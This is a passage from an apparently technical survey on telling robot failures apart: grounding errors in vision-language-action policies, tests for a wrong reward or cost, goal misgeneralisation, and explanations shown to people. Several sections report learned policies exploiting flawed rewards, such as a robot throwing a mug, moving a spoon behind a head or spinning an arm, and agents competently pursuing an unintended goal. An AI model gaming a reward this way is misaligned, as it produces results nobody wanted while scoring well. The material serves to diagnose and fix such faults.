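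Other measurements suggest where the connection fails. In one example, the researchers changed the instruction from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but the network's attention from the object's name stayed on the tomato sauce, which the robot then grasped. By their measure, the instruction contributed 26 to 28 per cent of the influence on π0.5's actions in LIBERO and 9.7 per cent on the physical arm. Training on the robot tasks also made the internal representation of an instruction depend more on the scene and less on the named object. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that none of this establishes the cause of the wrong choices.

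Fang and colleagues ran the same policy twice at each step, with and without the instruction, and treated the difference between the two movements as the effect of the words. When they amplified that difference by half, without retraining, π0.5's attempt rate for the named object rose from 30.8 to 40.5 per cent. This suggests that the instruction was already pushing the arm the right way, but too weakly. For OpenVLA-OFT, even tripling the difference raised the rate only from 4.7 to 5.8 per cent, so the instruction apparently had little effect to amplify.

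These results make it harder to separate failing to understand an instruction from failing to act on it. In a modular robot, an engineer can see in the log that the planner matched "BBQ sauce" to the wrong bottle, which is a grounding error. A VLA policy can encode the right name, move competently and still take the wrong bottle. The arm grasped the bottle it went for, so this isn't a motor error, but calling it a grounding error suggests that the robot misunderstood the words, which may not be true.

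The policy may also have learned the wrong objective. If every demonstration in a scene shows the same task, they fit two objectives equally well: doing what the instruction asks, and doing what people usually do in that scene. This is the identification problem again. Labels like Grislain and colleagues' "semantic misalignment" cover both a misread word and a learned habit. Clearer wording won't help with a habit if the network already registers the name, but demonstrations of several tasks in the same scene might. In one of Fang and colleagues' scenes, π0.5 had learned to stack cups and never managed to put a cup in a basket. After two demonstrations of the basket task, it succeeded in 8 of 10 trials.

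### Testing the language part on its own

Some end-to-end policies contain a language model that an engineer can question separately. Abbas and colleagues gave the language part of each of their three world-action models ten placement instructions. For each instruction, they asked which object should move, which object it should end up next to or on, and what the final relation should be. A response counted as correct only if all three answers were right. The table compares the answers with what the robots did when told to put the mustard to the right of the box.

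| Policy | Instructions read correctly, described from the moving object's side (of 10) | Read correctly, described from the other object's side (of 10) | Mustard placed, moving object's side (of 8) | Mustard placed, other object's side (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos3 Nano | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Cosmos3 Edge | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| FLUX 3 Action | 10 | 4 | 8 | 2 |

FLUX's language part reversed the relation in all six of its errors. It interpreted the reworded mustard instruction as placing the mustard to the left of the box. This fits the robot's failures, so a grounding error is a reasonable first guess. Nano's language part interpreted the same sentence correctly, including when it also received pictures from each of the eight starting positions, yet the robot failed every time. Nano's problem therefore probably lies in how the rest of the network uses the language part's interpretation.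 Rewording the instruction would have helped both robots, so a successful rewording isn't enough to distinguish the two faults.

The engineer should also test with pictures if the policy's language part receives them. FLUX's policy gives its language part only text. Nano made no mistakes on text alone, but with pictures and descriptions of the camera angles, it sometimes reversed the relation in two other instructions. A correct answer doesn't guarantee that the policy uses the same interpretation when it moves. Abbas and colleagues also made the questions easier by supplying a fixed list of objects and relations to choose from, and they don't claim that wrong answers caused the failed runs.

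### From pattern to likely cause

| Observed pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The robot goes for the named object but often fails to grasp or hold it | Motor error, or a perception error about the object's position |
| It takes the wrong object only when two look alike | Perception error |
| After a name swap, it competently takes the scene's usual object | A habit learned from demonstrations (mislearned objective), or a grounding error |
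| It follows name swaps but fails with some wordings, and its language part misreads those wordings | Grounding error |
| It follows name swaps but fails with some wordings that its language part reads correctly | Weak connection between the language part and the movement |
| It reaches for an object's old position after someone has moved or removed the object | A memorised movement, even if it looks like a missed grasp |
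| It does two tasks separately but not from one combined instruction | Planning error |
| It handles the named object well but brings about the wrong result | Possibly a wrong objective, which needs its own tests |

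## Testing whether the objective is wrong

A robot that picks up the right mug, handles it competently and still produces the wrong result may have the wrong objective. If it learned from an explicit reward or cost, an engineer can check this by using that reward or cost to score both the bad run and a run that people agree is good. If the bad run scores better, the reward or cost is wrong.

### Ng's helicopter test

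Ng sets out this test in the same lecture slides as his error analysis. In his example, engineers developing an autonomous helicopter build a simulator, choose a cost function J (the squared distance between the helicopter and where it should be), and use a reinforcement-learning algorithm to search in simulation for the controller that minimises J. The resulting controller flies much worse than a human pilot. The helicopter would fly well if the simulator were accurate, the algorithm had minimised J, and minimising J meant flying well. At least one of these assumptions is therefore false, and Ng checks them in order.

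1. Fly the learned controller in the simulator and in reality. If it flies well only in the simulator, the simulator is at fault.
2. Otherwise, calculate J for the human pilot and for the learned controller. If the human's cost is lower, the learning algorithm is at fault, because a better solution by its own measure existed and it didn't find it.
3. If the human's cost is equal or higher, J is at fault. The algorithm minimised J at least as well as the human did, and the helicopter still flew worse.

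One line of the slides speaks of "maximizing" J, but J is a cost, so lower is better.

*Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2022) repeats the comparison for a helicopter landing with its engine off, using a reward instead of a cost. Ng notes that the human's landing must be better than the robot's but need not be the best possible. He also advises running the comparison on many failures and counting how many are due to the scoring function and how many to the learning algorithm. If 95 per cent are due to the scoring function, even a perfect learning algorithm would remove only about 5 per cent of the errors. The reference can also be another system. In another version of the lecture, Ng compares two spam filters, using the better one as the reference. For a robot, an older policy that still does the task well could be used.

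### Two mugs and one cost

Suppose the mug robot again has to put a mug on a mark on the low shelf, and its designer scores each run by

J = final distance from the mark in cm + 0.5 × time in seconds.

Robots A and B both trained on this cost function, and both fail in simulation as well as on the real arm, so a bad simulator can't fully explain the failures. A person then completes the task by steering the same arm.

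| Run | Distance (cm) | Time (s) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person steering the arm | 1 | 12 | 1 + 6 = 7 |
| Robot A drops the mug, which breaks | 14 | 8 | 14 + 4 = 18 |
| Robot B throws the mug, which cracks | 4 | 2 | 4 + 1 = 5 |

Robot A's cost is higher than the person's, so the engineer should look for a fault in learning or execution. The person did the job with the same arm and gripper, so these are capable of it. But the person steered by eye, so the robot's camera may still be at fault. Robot B's cost is lower than the person's, so J is wrong. Further training on the same cost would at best make Robot B throw faster or more accurately.

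Robot A's result points to a fault in the learner, but the robot also trained on the same faulty cost. If the engineer improved only its learning algorithm, Robot A might start throwing mugs too. A better score for the human therefore doesn't prove that J is right, since the learner and the cost can both be wrong. The engineer should repeat the test after each repair.

Passing the test after a change to J is also weak evidence that J is right. If the designer cuts the weight on time from 0.5 to 0.2, the person's run costs 3.4 and Robot B's throw costs 4.4, so J ranks them correctly. But a throw that landed 1 cm from the mark in 2 seconds would cost only 1.4, because J still has no term for damage. A robot with enough practice could exploit that.

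The test also depends on a competent reference run. If the person took 30 seconds and left the mug 6 cm off target, their cost would be 21. Robot A's run would have a lower cost even though it broke the mug, and the engineer would wrongly conclude that J caused the drop. Carrying the mug by hand isn't a fair reference either, because the robot may be unable to do what a hand can.

A perception error can also look like a wrong cost if the distances come from the robot's camera. Suppose the camera places the mark 5 cm too far left. The person puts the mug on the real mark in 12 seconds, but the camera records a 5 cm miss, for a cost of 11. The robot puts its mug on the false mark in 8 seconds, for a cost of 4, so the test points to a wrong J. With distances from a ruler, the person's cost is 6 and the robot's is 9, so the test points to an execution error. Scoring the runs both ways is useful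 because a result that changes with the measurements suggests a perception error.

A VLA policy that learned only by imitation has no J to compare, so the engineer has to change the scene instead, as in the last section and in the CoinRun experiment below.

### Learned rewards that favour failure

Ng's comparison also works when a network has learned the reward from people's preferences. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, ran it on three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They used each task's known true reward to label the better run in each of 52,326 pairs. They trained a network to learn a reward from those labels, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

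| Task | New pairs that the learned reward ranked correctly (per cent) | Learned reward's score for its own policy | Learned reward's score for the policy trained on the true reward | Success of its own policy (per cent) | Success of the policy trained on the true reward (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6 | 45.0 | 3.4 | 10 | 83 |
| Feeding | 97.6 | 277.2 | 124.0 | 60 | 99 |
| Scratching | 92.8 | 16.6 | 10.3 | 1 | 97 |

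In every task, the learned reward gave the worse policy the higher score. Training had therefore succeeded at maximising the learned reward, and the reward itself was wrong.

The accuracy figures did not reveal these errors, because the test pairs came from the same kinds of run as the training pairs. In nearly all the feeding runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the signed distance between spoon and mouth (positive in front, negative behind) worked as well as the absolute distance. The network learned the signed version, so its reward kept rising as the spoon passed the mouth, and the trained robot moved the spoon behind the person's head. In the reaching task, the learned reward correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach, but gave a very high score to an arm that folded and then spun fast.

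Tien and colleagues call this *causal confusion*, meaning that the network relied on something that was merely correlated with good runs in its training data. Removing inputs that had no bearing on the true reward, such as joint angles and joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching policy. Higher accuracy on held-out pairs did not reliably indicate a better policy, and some learned rewards with over 99 per cent accuracy still produced bad policies.

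A *saliency map*, which measures how much the reward changes when each input changes slightly, can show where such a reward goes wrong. For the reaching robot, the map showed that the reward rose as the hand moved away from the target in one direction. It also rose with the speed of one joint, which explains the spinning. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) used saliency maps on simple grid worlds and Atari games. One learned reward closely matched the true reward on the training scenes, although it computed something different. In another case, adding a second goal block distorted the learned reward's outputs, but the reward still produced a good policy. A suspicious saliency map is therefore a reason to score some bad runs with the reward, but it doesn't prove that the robot will fail.

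### Training a fresh policy on the learned reward

A learned reward can be wrong even when the robot policy trained alongside it behaves well. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney et al., 2023) tested for this by freezing the learned reward and using it to train a new policy from scratch. If the reward captures the task, the new policy should do about as well as the original.

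In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, McKinney and colleagues varied how long the original policy practised between rounds of preference collection, without changing the number of preferences. More practice made the original policy better and the fresh policies worse. With long practice, nearly all the clips that the simulated judge compared showed good running. They suspect that the reward network therefore learned little about how to get from bad running to good, which a fresh policy needs to learn. They didn't find a similar effect of practice time in a simpler grid environment.

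That environment had two rooms, and the true reward was for staying in the inner one. The original policies rarely visited the outer room, so the data hardly constrained the learned reward there. With a single reward network, some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse. The network gave some unvisited squares rewards that were too high, which could attract a new policy. Averaging five reward networks lowered these rewards, and every new policy then did at least as well as the original. Averaging made hardly any difference to the original policies, so watching them would not have revealed the problem.

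A failed fresh policy doesn't prove that the reward is wrong, because training can also fail for other reasons. Ng's comparison of the two policies' learned rewards can distinguish these cases. If the fresh policy behaves worse than the original but gets a higher learned reward, the reward is wrong. If it gets a lower learned reward, training failed to find a policy that scores as high as the original. The distinction matters when an engineer wants to reuse the old reward to retrain a robot for a new gripper.

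The length of training can also change the result. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) repeated the fresh-policy test on rewards that its method had repaired, in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. New policies were nearly optimal in all three, but in the glucose task, performance got worse when training lasted much longer than it had during the repair. The paper recommends training new policies for the same number of steps as in the repair, which avoids the failure but also hides it. An engineer who plans to train for longer should therefore test the reward with training of that length.

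### Checks that need no training

Some faults in a reward are visible before any robot trains on it. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight checks and applies them to rewards from 19 papers on self-driving cars.

One check is to write down two outcomes that almost everyone would rank the same way, and see whether the reward function ranks them that way too. Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with a car that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. They could calculate both scores for nine of the ten papers they studied in detail, and seven of those nine reward functions gave the crash the higher score.

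The mug robot's cost function fails the same check. Suppose the mug starts 40 cm from the mark. A robot that does nothing has a cost of 40, while Robot A, which breaks the mug, has a cost of 18, so J ranks breaking the mug above leaving it alone. A short hand calculation would have shown this before either robot was trained, whereas Ng's test on Robot A pointed only to a problem with the learner.

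Knox and colleagues also calculate how much risk a reward accepts. They look for the success rate p at which taking the risk scores the same as doing nothing:

score for doing nothing = p × score for success + (1 − p) × score for failure.

Suppose a new reward gives the robot 10 points for putting a mug on the mark, −5 for breaking it and 0 for leaving it where it is. If the robot succeeds with probability p and otherwise breaks the mug, moving it scores better on average than leaving it when 10p > 5(1 − p), or p > 1/3. A robot that breaks three mugs in five therefore still does better than one that leaves them alone. If the owner accepts at most one broken mug in a hundred, the penalty has to be 990 points, since 0.99 × 10 = 0.01 × 990.

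By Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, none of the nine driving rewards required safer driving than that of a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Even under the most cautious reward, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drivers would have been acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing game, for which this standard is unfair. Because a heavy crash penalty could teach a car never to move, Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car's driving improves.

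After a robot misbehaves, the engineer can edit the bad behaviour out of the recorded run and score both versions. Suppose Robot B had set the mug down gently in the same place, 4 cm off, and taken 12 seconds. Its cost J would have been 10 instead of 5, so the throw itself lowered J by saving time.

Knox and colleagues also recommend looking for rewards that encourage a particular way of doing the task rather than its result. At least 13 of the 19 papers used such rewards, for example by rewarding cars for staying near the centre of the lane or penalising lane changes. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Of the eight of these 13 papers that the researchers examined closely, only three reported how the trained cars scored on their own reward. Without that score, a reader can't tell whether frequent collisions came from poor learning or from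 the reward.

Other warning signs are that the reward leaves out some outcomes, that two of its terms measure the same outcome, or that its designer retuned it until one particular learning algorithm behaved well. These signs don't prove that the reward is wrong. A reward can also pass all eight checks and still be wrong, because people can only compare the outcomes they think of.

### When the skill survives and the goal does not

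A robot can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a policy keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for a goal other than the one its training rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in deep reinforcement learning, using simple video games. In CoinRun, a character runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the character generally ran past it and competently reached the end.

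Langosco and colleagues counted it as a skill failure when the character died or got stuck, and as a goal failure when it reached the end without the coin. A character that ignored the coin would still sometimes hit it by accident, so they also measured how often the character would collect an invisible coin.

Ng's test alone would lead an engineer to the wrong repair here. A person who collects the coin scores higher than the trained character, so the test correctly places the fault in the learner. But more training on the same levels wouldn't help, because the character already does well on them. When the test faults the learner, the engineer also needs to check whether the robot competently did something else. If it did, the cause is a mislearned objective and the remedy is more varied training scenes. A policy with a misspecified reward, by contrast, scores well on that reward while doing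 something nobody wanted.

The identification problem can make it hard to say which goal the policy learned. The CoinRun character might have been running to the right or heading for the wall at the end. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the character ran through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the *critic*, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values just before the wall, so an engineer who inferred the policy's goal from the critic would have got it wrong.

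In another experiment, an agent in a maze learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When the researchers offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Its training was consistent with seeking either the colour or the shape. The mug robot would have the same problem if its training scenes contained a blue mug but no other mugs or blue objects. An engineer could test which feature the robot was following by offering it a green mug and a blue bowl.

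Langosco and colleagues also tried to distinguish the two kinds of failure mathematically. In a small grid world, they calculated whether a path was better explained by an agent heading for some square or by a fixed set of moves with no goal. When the policy walked to the place where the goal used to be, the probability that it was heading for a square was 0.9999. When a new starting point left the policy stuck, the probability was 0.07. A policy that reached the correct goal also got 0.9999, so the calculation can detect that a robot is pursuing a goal, but the engineer still has to check whether it is the right one. The calculation also requires a list of every possible goal, which makes it impractical for most robots.

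More varied training usually helps, but the amount needed differs between tasks. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced goal failures. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original result and found that spreading coins over the last 20 per cent of the level was enough for the character to find coins anywhere. In a maze where the cheese was placed near one corner, however, the agent kept using location as a cue until the cheese's possible positions covered quite a large region.

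Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why training may not correct a wrong goal if it rarely conflicts with the intended one. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the two goals call for different behaviour in only 1 per cent of training levels. A policy that always pursues the wrong goal then loses at most 0.01 on average, so training can stop at this policy if it only has to come within 0.02 of the best possible score. If the goals conflict in 90 per cent of levels after training, and the policy loses more than 0.5 in each of those, its average loss is more than 0.45. The paper's theorem shows that such a policy can exist, but not how likely training is to produce it.

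Their alternative is to train on the levels where the policy has the most *regret*, the gap between its score and the best achievable score. A policy that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese has moved, so those levels come up more often in training. With ideal training, the resulting policy stays close to the best score on any mixture of the available levels. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training on random levels, though they sometimes still learned the wrong goal. The guarantee also assumes that the trainers can create the unusual levels and that the reward is correct in them. A robot with a cost function like J would get the wrong reward in those levels.

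Similar failures occur in robot arms, such as the policies in the last section that were told to take a different object but competently picked up the one they usually handled in that scene. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) identifies the same pattern in VLA policies that have to pick one object out of several. It recommends training signals that penalise choosing the wrong object even when the grasp succeeds, and benchmarks that score object choice and grasping separately. Some of these cases may be goal misgeneralisation, though a failure to connect the instruction with the object can look the same.

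### When a person misjudges what the robot can do

A reward can fail because its designer was wrong about the robot or its surroundings. For example, a designer who thinks an arm is too slow to throw anything sees no need to penalise throwing. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) assume that the designer expects the robot to reach some situations and avoid others, and picks a reward that would achieve this in the world as the designer pictures it. They call the reward misspecified if some policy that maximises it in the robot's actual world breaks one of those expectations.

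They prove that sometimes no reward can suit both the world as the designer believes it to be and the world as it is. In their example, a robot faces two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, and it can do nothing further after pressing either. The designer believes the left switch is the safe one, but it is actually the unsafe one.

1. The robot acts only once, and in their formulation a reward attaches to an action in a given state. A reward can therefore only pay for pressing left or for pressing right.
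2. To get the safe result in the designer's picture, pressing left must pay more.
3. A robot that maximises this reward presses left and ends in the unsafe state.
4. A reward that pays more for pressing right would lead the robot to safety, but the designer would reject it, because in their picture it leads to the unsafe state.

Improving the learning algorithm can't help, and neither can asking the designer for their "true" reward, because the reward they gave is already correct given what they believe about the switches. Correcting that belief would solve the problem.

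The proof depends on rewarding the press itself. If the designer could reward arriving in the safe state, the same reward would work with either wiring. This is another reason to reward results instead of methods, as Knox and colleagues recommend. Rewarding results doesn't help when the robot can't achieve them. If the arm can't reach the deep kitchen shelf, a reward for getting the mug there may teach it to throw, and no reward will produce the careful placement the owner expects. A person steering the arm would fail too, so the engineer would have no competent run for Ng's test. If a competent run is hard to produce, the engineer has reason to suspect the expectation before the reward.

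Mechergui and Sreedharan also propose a way to recover the expectations from the reward. Their program finds the best policies in the world as the designer pictures it. It treats a state that all of them visit as a possible goal, and a state that none of them visit as possibly forbidden. It then looks for a policy in the robot's actual world that respects all these possible goals and prohibitions. If none exists, it generates a query about the conflicting states, such as whether the robot has to avoid a particular square.

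In tests on five kinds of grid world with up to 144 squares, the program asked an average of 1.4 to 14.3 questions and took less than four minutes. A simplified version of an earlier method, which infers a reward and can't ask questions, usually broke at least one expectation. The answers to the program's questions came from the known correct solution, not from people, who can be inconsistent. The program needs an accurate description of what the designer believes, which an engineer with a failing robot rarely has. It doesn't check for bugs in the reward's code. An engineer can look for those by scoring a few runs by hand and comparing the scores with the robot's log.

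## Which explanations help a person tell the causes apart

Testing a robot's objective requires access to its reward function or a person who can steer the arm well. The owner of a kitchen robot usually has neither, so they depend on whatever explanation comes with the failure. An explanation helps them tell a wrong objective from an execution error only if it shows what the robot was trying to do, what stopped it, or both. Many explanations show only one, and researchers often ask people how much they trust the robot afterwards instead of asking them to name the cause.

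### Pictures of what the policy attends to

Peng, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adaptation via Human Diagnosis of Task Distribution Shift*, considered policies that can do many tasks and take a goal as input. When such a policy fails, it may have inferred the wrong goal (a "what" failure), or it may have the right goal but not know which actions achieve it (a "how" failure). They expected this distinction to matter for fine-tuning, which means training the policy further on a small amount of new data.

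One policy uses attention, a mechanism that gives some inputs more weight than others, to produce a masked image that shows a person which parts of the scene the policy treats as relevant to its task. In experiments with both step-by-step and continuous movement, participants identified the type of failure significantly better with the mask than from the agent's actions alone. Fine-tuning with the participants' diagnoses also improved performance.

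Suppose a robot told to fetch the blue mug knocks over the green one, and a mask hides every object that doesn't influence the robot's policy. If only the green mug is visible, the robot was trying to fetch the wrong mug. If the blue mug is visible, the arm probably hit the green one on the way. A video of the arm might look the same in both cases. But the mask doesn't show what the policy was trained to do with the objects. If the policy was rewarded for the mug's height, the mask would leave the blue mug and the shelf visible, just as it would with the correct objective, and the robot would still toss the mug.

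*Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) takes a related approach with agents that learned to play video games. It compares the agent's attention with a model of where people look, both in ordinary play and when the agent makes a mistake. If the agent's attention is less like a person's during mistakes, the likely fault is "bad perception". If it is more like a person's, the agent had the right visual information and chose badly, which the paper calls "bad policy". In Montezuma's Revenge, attention became less human-like in failures, and in one example the agent missed an enemy that a person would have watched. In another case, both the agent and the human model attended to the ball, but the agent still made a mistake. "Bad policy" covers both a wrong goal and poor movement, so the comparison can suggest a perception error but can't tell those two apart.

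A screen that displays a goal read from the network's internal activity, such as "goal: blue mug", may just be repeating the instruction. *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (2026) tested such read-outs as a warning system. They flagged all 95 runs in which the robot did something its instruction had forbidden, but also all 25 runs in which the robot had received a negated instruction and merely stalled. Because the read-outs reflected the goal named in the instruction, they did no better than a rule that looks for the word "not". They were more informative about whether a robot had followed a redirection, but a separate classifier that used only images and text did about as well.

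### The same policy in a changed scene

A *counterfactual demonstration* shows the same policy running with one thing in the scene changed, beside the failed run. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) introduces the idea with a factory-trained robot that crashes into a coffee table while fetching its owner's glass mug. The owner might blame the table or the position of the mug. If the owner then sees the robot fetch a ceramic mug from the same place, the mug's material becomes the likely cause.

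The method has five steps.

1. The robot attempts the task in a new scene, and the user judges whether it failed.
2. If it did, the user demonstrates the task once in the same scene, because the robot can't produce a successful run there itself.
3. A program edits the scene by changing colours or shapes, or by adding or removing objects. It runs the policy in each edited scene and looks for the smallest change that makes the policy act like the user.
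4. The user compares the failed run with the counterfactual one and decides whether the changed feature should matter for the task.
5. If it shouldn't, the program copies the user's demonstration with that feature varied and the actions unchanged, then fine-tunes the policy on the copies.

The search in the third step solves this problem:

minimise Σ 1[φ(s) ≠ φ(s′)], subject to |a′ₜ − aₜ| < ε at every step t.

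Here s is the scene in which the robot failed and s′ is the edited scene. The function φ lists the features of every object, such as its colour and shape. The term 1[…] equals 1 if a feature differs between the two scenes and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the changed features. The action aₜ is what the person did at step t in the original scene, a′ₜ is what the policy does at that step in the edited scene, and ε is the largest difference that still counts as a match.

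Suppose the mug robot reaches for the green mug when asked for the blue one, and ε is 1 cm. The program might find the following.

| Change to the scene | Features changed | Largest gap between the policy's and the person's movements | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14 cm | No |
| Shelf painted white | 1 | 14 cm | No |
| Green mug made red | 1 | 0.6 cm | Yes |
| Green mug made red and shelf painted white | 2 | 0.5 cm | Yes |

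A counterfactual explanation would select the red mug, because that is the smallest change that works. The owner learns that the other mug's colour caused the failure, but not why. The policy may have mistaken green for blue, or demonstrations may have taught it to fetch green mugs. The counterfactual narrows down a "what" failure but does not separate a perception error from a mislearned objective.

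The fourth step relies on the user's judgment because the program has no information about what the user wants. If a robot fetches apples but fails with oranges, the counterfactual replaces the orange with an apple. A user who asked for any fruit would call the kind of fruit irrelevant, and the robot should learn to treat oranges like apples. A user who wanted an orange would reject the counterfactual, because fetching an apple wouldn't be a success.

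### How well people named the changed feature

Peng and colleagues ran a pilot to see how people managed without counterfactuals. Five participants each saw five tasks in VIMA, a simulated tabletop where an arm puts one object on another, and had to choose the features that mattered. None of them did better than chance. Two chose too many features because they weren't sure which ones affected the robot. When told to put a flower on a pan, for example, they added the colours of both objects. The other three chose too few because they didn't imagine that the objects might look different in another scene. When told to put an object on the blue pan, they listed the colour of the target but not its shape.

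In the main study, 20 participants did 12 tasks in three simulated environments: a flat space with a goal to reach, a set of rooms with a key and a locked door, and VIMA. In each test, something had changed since training, such as an object's colour, the presence of a distracting object, or a location. Participants had to name the changed object and the changed feature, or answer "none" if the cause wasn't among the listed features. They were significantly more accurate when they saw counterfactuals than when they saw only the failed behaviour (p < 0.001 in every environment). The improvement was largest in VIMA, which has 29 shapes and 81 colours.

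It is unclear how the researchers divided the participants. They call the design "between-subject", meaning that different people saw the versions with and without the counterfactual. But they describe showing each task without a counterfactual, collecting answers, "next" showing the counterfactual, and repeating the questions. They report 240 responses, which matches 20 people answering 12 tasks once each, whereas answering every task twice would have given 480. If participants did answer twice, some of the gain may have come from a second look. The researchers compared the two versions with a chi-squared test, which normally assumes that answers are independent, but each person gave several.

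A larger reservation is that the search had already done most of the diagnosis. When two runs differ in the colour of one object, the participant only has to notice the colour. The study shows that people can read the comparison and that they need it, but a real robot's counterfactuals may be wrong or missing. The researchers used a perfect demonstrator instead of the participants' own demonstrations, and they had a complete list of the features that could change. The search also tried every possible edit, running the policy for each one. A VIMA scene with four objects has 432 ways to change one colour or shape and about 79,000 ways to change two.

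Peng and colleagues also tested whether participants took their own goal into account. In some tasks the changed feature mattered, as when the instruction was to go to the blue object and the counterfactual showed the policy going to a red one. Participants correctly rejected such counterfactuals 79 per cent of the time. In the other 21 per cent, their answers would have taught the robot to ignore a feature they cared about. They answered differently when the same kind of change didn't matter (p < 0.001), so they weren't simply accepting whatever the program suggested.

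This result concerns whether people can state their own goal when prompted by an example, which is a different skill from working out the robot's goal. *Leveraging Humans to Detect and Fix Representation Misalignment* (Peng, 2023), a thesis on the same method, describes two possible errors: failing to infer the user's true reward and failing to take the right actions. But the participants in the 2023 study named a visual feature, which either error could explain.

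The study didn't include motor faults, so nobody had to decide whether an object had slipped because of its colour or because of worn finger pads. In VIMA, the policy chooses whole pick-and-place moves by specifying where the gripper should go, and all the failures came from changes to the scene.

### Motions that show the goal and the obstacle

In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) designed motions meant to show both what a robot is trying to do and why it can't. If a robot grips a cup that is too heavy and simply stops, an observer may not know that it meant to lift the cup. Earlier robots repeated the failing action, reaching for the cup again and again. Kwon and colleagues' robot keeps its gripper on the cup and raises its elbow, as if straining to lift. If a shelf won't move, the robot leans its body towards it while its hand stays put.

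A program finds these motions automatically. It takes the movement g that the gripper would have made if nothing had stopped it, and looks for a motion in which the elbow, shoulder and base copy it. If one of these parts moves by v, at an angle θ to g, the program scores the movement as

|v| × |g| × (cos θ)ᵏ.

The calculation searches for the movement with the highest total score over the body parts, with a penalty for jerkiness. The gripper has to stay where it got stuck, and the robot mustn't collide with anything. The score uses the cosine of the angle between a body part's movement and the intended direction, raised to the power k, so a larger k favours moving in the right direction over moving far. With k = 3, the value used in the experiments, an elbow that moves at 60 degrees to the intended direction has to move eight times as far to get the same score as one that moves straight,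 because (cos 60°)³ = 1/8. The calculation takes from half a second to a few seconds, so a robot could do it when it gets stuck.

More literal imitations worked less well. Copying the joint-angle changes that a successful lift would have required made the elbow go down. Copying the path that each body part would have taken in a successful push made the robot swing to the left. Using the elbow to act out the hand's movement gave clearer results, although the elbow doesn't move that way in a real lift.

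To set the timing and the number of repetitions, the researchers asked two groups of 60 people to compare videos. People preferred a fast attempt with a slower return, and they preferred three repetitions to one. The main study compared the new motions with repeated failures. Each of its 120 participants saw a simulated robot fail at one of five tasks, such as lifting the heavy cup or opening a locked cabinet.

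| Result | Repeated failure | Expressive motion |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who picked the right goal (per cent) | 60 | 95 |
| Average rank of the right goal among four | 1.65 | 1.05 |
| Average rank of the right cause | 3.02 | 1.98 |

The goal was already fairly obvious when the robot reached for a cup, so the largest gains were in pushing tasks. Without the expressive motion, participants were worse at identifying the cause than the goal. They rated five causes, and if they ranked the same five, random ordering would put the right one third on average, so people who saw repeated failures seem to have done no better than guessing. The expressive motion moved the right cause to about second place, and participants who saw it were also more likely to describe the cause correctly in their own words.

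Two of the five causes, a heavy cup and a weak arm, counted as plausible because they produce the same motion. The wrong causes were a breakdown or software crash, not knowing how to do the task, and waiting for permission. A person can therefore use the motions to tell "can't" from "doesn't know how", but not a problem with the object from a weak arm.

The method also works only for tasks in which the gripper gets stuck on the way to a known position. Kwon and colleagues note that it can't express problems with grasping or perception. It wouldn't help, for example, with a mug that keeps slipping out of the gripper. The method could reveal a wrong goal, because the robot would act out whatever goal it has. If the robot's target was on the wrong side of the shelf and it got stuck, it would lean towards the wrong side. But this requires the robot to get stuck and its software to contain an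 explicit target position, which a VLA policy usually lacks.

### Sentences that name a cause

Spoken or written explanations can state the cause, provided the robot's software has identified it. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, tested which information people without robotics training need. A simulated robot had to move an object from a dining table to a kitchen counter, and each participant got no explanation or one of four kinds. The simplest gave only the failed action (the robot could not find the object). The other three added the reason (the object was hidden from view), the last successful step (the robot had finished scanning), or both. Explanations with both were the most effective at helping people identify the failure and a solution.

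In *Explainable AI for System Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2020), an earlier version of the study, 45 participants each watched 12 robot failures drawn from six causes. When the explanation named only the failed action, it was the same for a lost robot and a robot with malfunctioning motors: the robot "could not navigate to the desired object". Adding the reason distinguished the two. Participants who got the reason chose the right remedy significantly more often than those who got only the failed action or no explanation. Any explanation made participants more confident, so a person's confidence is poor evidence that they have identified the cause.

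*Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) gives a parts-sorting example in which a robot fails to pick up a screw either because the screw is out of reach or because something blocks the robot's view. A coworker who hears only that the robot couldn't pick up the screw may move the container when they should have cleared the view. The study of 186 people measured how understandable and well timed the explanations seemed and how people perceived the robot, so it doesn't show whether they could name the cause. In *REX* (2024), people gave higher trust and satisfaction scores when explanations included the reasoning behind a conflict and its repair, but those scores don't measure whether people could identify the cause either.

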